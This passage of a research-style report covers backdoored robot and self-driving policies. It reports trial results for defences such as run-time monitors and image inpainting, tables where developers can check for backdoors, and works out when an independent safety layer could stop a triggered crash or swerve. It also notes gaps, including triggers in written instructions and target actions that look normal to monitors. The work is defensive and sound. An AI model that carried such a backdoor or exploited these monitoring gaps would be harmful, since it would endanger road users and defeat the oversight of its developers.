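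In simulated robot-arm tasks, an undefended model failed every time the trigger appeared. With the defence, it completed 84% to 98% of triggered tasks, depending on the attack and the type of task, and its performance without the trigger hardly changed. Compressing the images or adding noise to them did not help, because the trigger survived both. The monitor detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered episodes with one attack and all 2,000 with the other.

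It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes with either attack, but with that many trials the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. If the same limit applied to cars and each drive counted as one episode, 1,000 cars making four drives a day could produce up to six false alarms daily.

The results were weaker on a real robot arm. In one task, the trigger cut successes from 17 out of 30 to 1, and the defence raised them to 15. In the other, successes fell from 28 to 1 and rose to 24. An unpoisoned model succeeded 26 times on the first task, so the backdoor had already harmed normal performance enough for a careful buyer to notice.

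Painting over part of the image is especially risky in a car. The program may cover about 6% of the picture. In a 1,600 by 900 pixel image from the camera used in the sticker calculation (focal length 1,000 pixels), that is about ten times the area a pedestrian fills at 10 metres. If the trigger were a red balloon, the program might erase the child holding it. Fu and colleagues exclude triggers that can't be separated from important objects, as well as non-visual triggers. They also exclude attackers who design around the defence, so they give no figures for how well it works against them.

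The defence would also not detect a trigger in the written instruction, because it examines images. *AttackVLA* (2025) tested using a language model to check each instruction for a trigger, but the attack still produced the attacker's chosen behaviour in 54.67% of cases on average.

These experiments all used games or robot arms. Searches up to October 2026 found no run-time defence tested on a backdoored driving policy. The attention filter for Wayformer runs during driving, but it protects a prediction model.

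### Where a developer can check

No single check covers all the ways in which an attacker can plant a backdoor:

| Check | What the developer needs | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The full dataset | False labels, actions and rewards | A backdoor added by an outside trainer or in a downloaded model |
| Finished model | Usually the weights and clean data | A small patch with one fixed target | A trigger made of ordinary traffic |
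| Run-time monitor | Records of normal behaviour | Unfamiliar actions or internal activity | A target action that looks normal |
| Independent safety layer | Separate software and sensors | A manoeuvre towards an obstacle it can detect | Unnecessary braking |

Data checks work best when they compare records that should agree, such as rewards and recorded motion. The off-road check for forecasts works the same way. For controllers with only a few settings, limiting the response during tuning can replace detection.

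An independent safety layer is a separate program that blocks dangerous commands, whatever their cause. In the *Stop-and-Go* crash, the cars were 2.2 metres apart and closing at about 1.8 metres per second. The automated car hit the car ahead one second later, which implies that it was accelerating at roughly 0.8 metres per second squared. Half a second into the attack, the gap would be 1.2 metres and the closing speed 2.2 metres per second. Braking at 3 metres per second squared would then bring the closing speed to zero within about 0.8 metres, so a simple safety layer that took half a second to react could have prevented the crash.

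A swerve leaves less time. If the car accelerates sideways at a for t seconds before the layer steers it back equally hard, it drifts

$$\tfrac12at^2+\tfrac12at^2=at^2$$

If the car has 0.8 metres to spare and accelerates sideways at 4 metres per second squared, the layer has to react within 0.45 seconds. It also needs the position of the edge of the lane, and it can't rely on a poisoned lane detector for this.

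The layer therefore helps only if it doesn't share the faulty part. In the lidar attacks, the sensor still received reflections from the hidden car, but the model misinterpreted them. A layer that brakes for any solid cluster of points ahead would react to the car without recognising it. It would also brake for some harmless objects, such as a cloud of spray, and each unnecessary stop could cause a rear-end collision. The layer can't do much about a backdoor that makes the car brake, because overriding a brake command is dangerous when the obstacle is real.

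### Untested against coordinated cars

Chen and colleagues tried only smoothing and DP-SGD against their multi-vehicle triggers. They ruled out the projection, BIRD and the usual image defences because they considered them designed for static patches. Four of BIRD's five developers also worked on the multi-vehicle attack, so they knew BIRD's limits well. But its results in the blocking game suggest that it was worth testing. The projection is less promising, since it would leave two ordinary cars in the input.

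A limited search found no later test of any other defence on these triggers, though one may exist. A test of a run-time monitor would need clean drives in which two cars pass together and the ego vehicle carries on correctly. Without them, the monitor would flag every such scene as unfamiliar, whether or not the policy had a backdoor.
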